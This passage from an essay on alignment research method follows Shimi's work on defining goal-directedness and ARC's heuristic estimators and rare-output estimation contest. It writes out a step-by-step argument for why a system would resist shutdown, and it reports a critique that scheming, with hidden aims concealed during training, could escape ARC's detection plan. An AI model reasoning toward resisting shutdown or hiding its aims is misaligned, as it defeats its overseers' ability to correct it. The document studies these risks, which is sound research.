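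Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier urged Shimi to start from the risk arguments, worried about Shimi's plan to test a definition against philosophical intuitions first and against those arguments second. A definition that served the arguments well but conflicted with an intuition might never reach the second test. For instance, many people would refuse to call a table of stored choices goal-directed, even if it resisted shutdown. Kokotajlo wanted to use intuitions to guide the search for a definition, but not to rule one out.

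Shimi conceded most of this. He agreed that a definition could discard some of the intuitions if it worked for the arguments, and admitted that he had been losing faith in his distinction between the approaches. He still expected it to be more efficient to find a core concept first and fit it to alignment later. By the time he wrote *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, he had noticed that he was arguing both that researchers should always start from a concept's applications when clarifying it and that they shouldn't do so for goal-directedness. He dropped the second position, and offered the constraints he had derived from four applications as his best answer to his old argument.

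That answer shows that working backwards can produce something, but it leaves open which step of the old argument was wrong. The weak step seems to be the assumption that an argument that uses the word "goal" needs everything people mean by it. The argument about shutdown, for example, can do without the word:

1. The system chooses between actions by comparing their likely effects on some later outcome.
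2. It predicts that a shutdown would make the preferred outcome less likely.
3. It has an action available that would prevent the shutdown.
4. It will therefore tend to choose that action, unless the action costs too much in other ways.

A chess program that plans its moves meets the first condition but not the second, because its model of the game doesn't include its own off switch. Both the chess program and a system that resists shutdown are "trying to win" in the ordinary sense, but the rewritten argument distinguishes them. Some vagueness remains in "compares" and "predicts", but a researcher can investigate them experimentally by changing what the system has learned about the effects of a shutdown and seeing whether its choice changes.

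Shimi's regress therefore stops only for arguments that a researcher can restate without the disputed word or a synonym for it.

### Uses that exclude nothing

Another objection is that almost anything can count as a use. Shimi wrote that "everything can count as an application here", including curiosity and the advancement of knowledge. He wanted to reassure theoretical researchers, who are tired of inventing practical benefits for their funding applications. But somebody who has drifted into studying the properties of a convenient formula can also say that she is curious about it. If curiosity is enough, every definition has a use, and the advice to name one doesn't rule out any of them.

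Shimi partly anticipated this, saying that he wasn't adding a constraint to research but making an input explicit, as when a programmer declares that a function takes a parameter. On that reading, any constraint comes from the particular use. "I want to know which trained systems will resist shutdown" rules out many definitions of goal-directedness, while "I am curious about goals" rules out none. This is a reasonable defence of his definition of deconfusion, but it weakens his claim that deconfusion is easier to falsify than most formal research because it always has an intended application. An application makes falsification easier only if some candidate definitions could fail it.

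### Uses that change the subject

Strawson's complaint against Carnap, that replacing a concept changes the subject, applies more strongly to a definition built for a single argument. A simple argument for concern about AI has two premises: advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, and goal-directed systems resist shutdown. Suppose a researcher defines a goal-directed system as one that resists shutdown, in order to make this argument work. The second premise is then true by definition, but the first becomes the claim that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

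People often accept the first premise because goals are useful, so developers will want systems that have them. This is a reason to expect goals in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't support the redefined premise. Someone who switches between the two senses without noticing makes a mistake that Shimi calls a "self motte-and-bailey". He lists it among the confusions that deconfusion should remove, but a definition made to fit one argument can introduce it.

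The remedy is to require that people can check whether a system satisfies the definition without first knowing whether the argument's conclusion is true of that system. Shimi's plan to look for simpler conditions behind each convergent subgoal met this requirement, because a theorem or an experiment would still have to connect those conditions to the subgoals.

The difficulty may be general. Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck see a tension between two of Carnap's criteria, similarity and fruitfulness, and call it the paradox of adequate formalisation. A definition very close to the old concept will teach us little, while one that departs from it may teach us a lot about something else. Naming the use helps a researcher decide which departures are harmless, though the tension remains. For example, a definition for a tool that detects resistance to shutdown can safely exclude rocks, thermostats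 and chess programs, but not systems that resist shutdown without planning.

### Heuristic arguments before they had a benchmark

Over several years, a research group sometimes publishes increasingly precise accounts of what it wants a definition for, so outsiders can see where the vagueness goes. One example is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) wanted to formalise a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use when they can't prove something. If nothing suggests that two events are related, mathematicians treat the events as independent and multiply their probabilities.

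Conclusions that rest on assumed independence are always open to revision. For example, about one number in nine near 10,000 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for roughly one number in a hundred, so we should expect about one pair of these "twin primes" between 10,000 and 10,100. Somebody may then point out that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. The known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30% for large numbers. By the same reasoning, we would expect plenty of pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, until we noticed that one of the two must be even.

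Christiano and his co-authors asked for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They listed six properties that it should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If an argument proves that a quantity is at least zero, so is its estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
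- Repeating or rearranging arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator that had all six. Some of these properties can decisively rule out a candidate. One example is a program that always returns the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The program estimates AB as ½, and does the same for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products is 1 and the rest are 0, so their true sum is 1, but the program's estimates add up to 2, which breaks the rule about sums.

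The fourth and sixth properties can't rule anything out as clearly, because someone has to judge whether an argument is irrelevant or gives a reason to think that X and Y are related. Christiano and colleagues label both properties informal. These judgements are central to the reasoning they wanted to capture, so the list of requirements makes the easier parts of the concept precise but only restates the vague part.

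The overall aim had the same problem. A good estimator was supposed to accept as many intuitively valid arguments as possible without accepting spurious ones, but Christiano and his co-authors had only a partial substitute for a definition of a spurious argument. For some quantities, such as the number of twin primes below a large N, any significant change to the accepted estimate would astonish mathematicians, so an argument for such a change is probably spurious. An estimator should stay close to the accepted value in these cases, even if an adversary supplies misleading arguments. Anyone could meet this requirement for a fixed list of cases by writing the answers into the program, so the team planned to test estimators on a large private set of examples.

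Two people could agree that a program had failed this test even if they disagreed about what makes an argument spurious. But the right answers came from mathematicians' intuitions, and the use was very broad. Although the appendices discuss applications to machine learning, the stated ambition was to formalise the whole range of heuristic arguments in mathematical practice, which is close to the forward approach.

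*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates for some recognisable class of quantities are always 5 too low, it should already have added the 5. The paper also gives more weight to neural networks as the reason for the research. If a network does something terrible with probability p, it may take about 1/p test runs to see it happen. Heuristic arguments don't require the certainty of a formal proof, which is usually out of reach for large networks. They also don't have to be short enough for a person to understand, and a network's behaviour may have no explanation that short.

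### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC chose a narrower target in *Competing with sampling*, which starts from a simple plan for preventing disasters. Developers build a detector that labels each output of an AI model as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that are likely to cause catastrophic outputs, and train the model not to produce those outputs. To do this, they need to know how often the detector would label an output catastrophic across a range of inputs. Trying inputs at random is the obvious method, but it is hopeless for very rare events.

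Knowing the system's structure might help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling whole catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition separately would take about three million runs in total.

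ARC turned this hope into a claim that it calls the matching sampling principle. For every type of network there should be an estimator that receives the network's parameters, a short explanation of their structure, and a tolerance ε. In the first version of the principle, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its result must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output).

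The right-hand side is the expected squared error from spending the same time on random runs. If the output has a variance of 1 and there is time for 10,000 runs, sampling typically misses the true average by 0.01, and the estimator must do no worse. ARC writes that it previously had no particular benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough.

Because the statement was fairly exact, ARC could see a loophole in it. The explanation could contain the answer, and the estimator could copy it. ARC therefore changed the claim so that the estimator gets a randomly chosen question about the network and must have a competitive average error over these questions. A short explanation can't list the answers to all of them. Another version requires that someone can find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network, since a good explanation is little use if nobody can find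 it.

One requirement is still vague, because the estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't define. Roughly, it should deduce the average from the network's structure instead of inferring it from a sample. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs returns 0 on average, but an estimator runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should report 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output for only those hundred inputs and nothing in the network's structure suggests that the others resemble them. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. It offers the rule of thumb that the method should avoid random sampling, though this isn't entirely correct.

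Specifying the use more precisely removed much of the vagueness. ARC no longer needs a definition of "spurious" to tell whether an estimate is good, since anyone with enough computing power can measure the error. The rest of the vagueness moved to the question of whether a method is the kind ARC was looking for, which people still have to judge.

A second gap lies between the benchmark and the original use. Matching sampling is a lenient requirement for the rare events that ARC worries about. Suppose a network produces a catastrophe once in a million runs, and count a catastrophe as 1 and anything else as 0. The variance is then about 10⁻⁶. With time for 10,000 runs, the first version of the principle allows a squared error of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰. An estimator that always estimates zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², so it meets the bound, as it would for any budget below about a million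 runs. (This calculation is not ARC's, but it follows from the inequality.) The principle is working as stated, since sampling is just as uninformative at that budget, but a developer who wants to prevent the catastrophe needs a method that does much better than sampling. ARC expects, though nobody has proved, that a mechanistic method which matches sampling on every network would far outperform it on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

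### What the sharper target produced

ARC says research sped up after the change. It found competitive methods for several problems about random mathematical objects, such as the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions. The main result so far, from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), is about multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In this basic type of network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every resulting number.

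Calculation can be more accurate than sampling, even for a single unit. Suppose the unit takes a random input from the standard normal distribution and replaces negative numbers with zero. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.006.

Wu and colleagues estimate a whole network's average output by passing a summary of the probabilities from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which include the average of each number in the layer, the covariance of each pair, and higher-order terms that measure how far the joint distribution departs from a bell curve. The method approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. A more accurate estimate requires higher-order cumulants and therefore more computation.

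For networks of a fixed depth, a version of the method provably needs time proportional to n/ε² for a squared error of about ε², where n is the width of each layer, while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers only networks whose fixed functions are polynomials, and it requires a fairly small ε. In experiments with 4 hidden layers of width 256, the methods outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage also grew as the event in question became rarer. That is the most encouraging result for the intended use, although these networks were untrained.

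In an earlier experiment closer to real use, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in language models. The method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the method they compared it with. This was an early attempt, so it doesn't settle much, but unlike the 2026 theorems, it is evidence about trained models.

The newer methods are known to do worse on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers of width n and cumulants up to order K, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. For K = 3 and a width of 256, going from 4 layers to 32 would raise this limit by a factor of 8³ = 512.

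In 2026, ARC opened the problem to outsiders with a contest on AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and have to estimate their average outputs within a computing budget. They may use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The results of the first full round went against this expectation, at least for the algorithms that people found. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods based on cumulants would be more competitive:

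| Setting | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment of Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Contest warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

By the conjecture, Phase 2 is about as favourable to these methods as the original experiment, though AIcrowd still expects 16 layers to be a challenge. Whether changing the networks counts as moving the goalposts depends on what the contest is for. If ARC wants better cumulant methods, it makes sense to choose networks on which such methods have a chance. If the aim is to find out whether mechanistic methods can match sampling in general, Phase 1 is more informative, because the principle is supposed to hold for every type of network. Even so, failures in Phase 1 don't refute the principle. The principle is that a suitable estimator exists, and the benchmark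 can rule out particular methods but can't show that none would work.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a contestant compiled with the help of a language model, reports one participant's measurements, in which the gain from ARC's own third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. Several teams got better results by using the calculated averages to reduce the random error of a sample. The census covers only contestants who published their methods, and those at the top of the leaderboard published nothing. One participant counted 864 entries that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

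In Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, the write-up *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a fixed mixture of 75% propagation and 25% sampling. The contestant measured its error at about 25% below the baseline on 100 public test networks. It isn't obvious whether a success like this counts for or against ARC's approach. The mixture isn't mechanistic by the rule of thumb, because it samples, but three-quarters of its answer comes from deduction.

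In such cases, ARC uses the score to measure a method's accuracy and its own judgement to decide whether the method is the kind it wanted. Besides the prizes for the best scores, it offers $10,000 and then $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. *ARC's Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) explain that ARC awards these at its discretion and prefers "mechanistic" ideas, though it will consider clever sampling methods that are based on interesting observations about structure.

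### Criticism of ARC's use-case

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is a series of posts by a former ARC researcher who became sceptical after a little more than a year there. One objection in the discussion concerns scheming, in which a system behaves well for now so that it can pursue a hidden aim later. Training allocates a network's limited parameters to whatever improves its performance. An explanation also has a limited length, so something has to determine what it covers. Scheming may not affect the network's performance during training, so a process that explains whatever matters for performance could leave it out. The explanation would have to include scheming reliably without using space on the countless other things that don't affect performance, and the critic didn't see how anyone could arrange this.

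The contest can't resolve this objection, because a random network has no hidden aims and needs no explanation beyond its weights. ARC is betting that researchers will first find methods for random networks and can then adapt them to each step of training. ARC had described finding sufficiently specific explanations as the likely main technical risk of an earlier plan, and the sharper target postpones this risk without reducing it.

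Some people defend the research without relying on the specific plan. One person at ARC has argued that a framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something. That may well be true, but we can't use "useful for something" to judge whether a particular definition of an estimator is adequate. Opinion has also moved in ARC's favour. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* partially retracts the criticism of someone who had spent about three months working at ARC.

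### A test for the use itself

These disputes suggest three questions to ask about a use before relying on it. They are the author's inference from the cases and not a published criterion:

1. Can we state the use without the term we are trying to define?
2. Could a candidate definition fail to serve it?
3. Would two people who disagree about the concept agree that the candidate had failed?

The first question is meant to catch Shimi's regress, and the second to catch curiosity. The third is there because a use can have definite requirements that only one person can apply. Shimi gives a similar sign of confusion, a disagreement in which the two sides never find the point on which it turns. Here is how his four applications of goal-directedness do:

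| Use | Stated without the term? | Can a candidate fail? | Would people agree that it failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining convergent subgoals | Yes: which systems will protect themselves or gather resources? | Yes, if it gives a low score to a system that does so | Mostly, when the behaviour is visible |
| Replacing optimal policies | Partly: it must cover competent systems that people build, but what should it leave out? | Yes, if it leaves out AlphaGo | Yes for AlphaGo, less so for a weak player who is "really trying" |
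| Grounding inner alignment | Partly: "pursues a different objective" is nearly the same idea | Yes, if the arguments don't apply to a trained system that scores high | Doubtful, because people dispute when the arguments apply |
| Ranking approval-directed systems lower | No: the requirement is that they are less goal-directed | Yes, if it ranks them level with pure maximisers | No: they could agree on the ranking but not on whether it is wrong |

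The regress argument is right about the last row but mostly wrong about the first. Shimi may have found the first use so unhelpful at the start of 2021 because he asked what Omohundro's arguments assume about goals rather than which systems those arguments are supposed to pick out.

A use that fails the first question can sometimes be repaired. People call approval-directed systems less goal-directed partly because they expect such systems to lack some of the convergent subgoals of a competent maximiser. If that is the reason, researchers could train both kinds of system and compare how often each resists shutdown. The requirement that a definition rank approval-directed systems as less goal-directed would then be a testable prediction, and would no longer depend on anyone's sense of what a goal is. If approval-directed systems resisted shutdown just as often, a definition that ranked them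 lower would be a bad one for this purpose.

ARC's 2022 target fails the first question because it requires an estimator that accepts valid heuristic arguments and rejects spurious ones. ARC's private set of examples was a way to do better on the other two questions. In the later benchmark, accuracy and computing time pass all three, but the term "mechanistic" still fails the third.

The questions don't test whether a use is worth serving. "Estimate the average output of a random network with 32 layers better than sampling does" passes all of them easily, but nobody needs to know the average output of a random network for its own sake. A group could improve its score on such a problem for years without learning how to find a rare catastrophe in a trained model. That would be drift again, in the use rather than the definition. Checking for it requires trying the methods on small trained networks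 early, even while they still do worse than sampling there.
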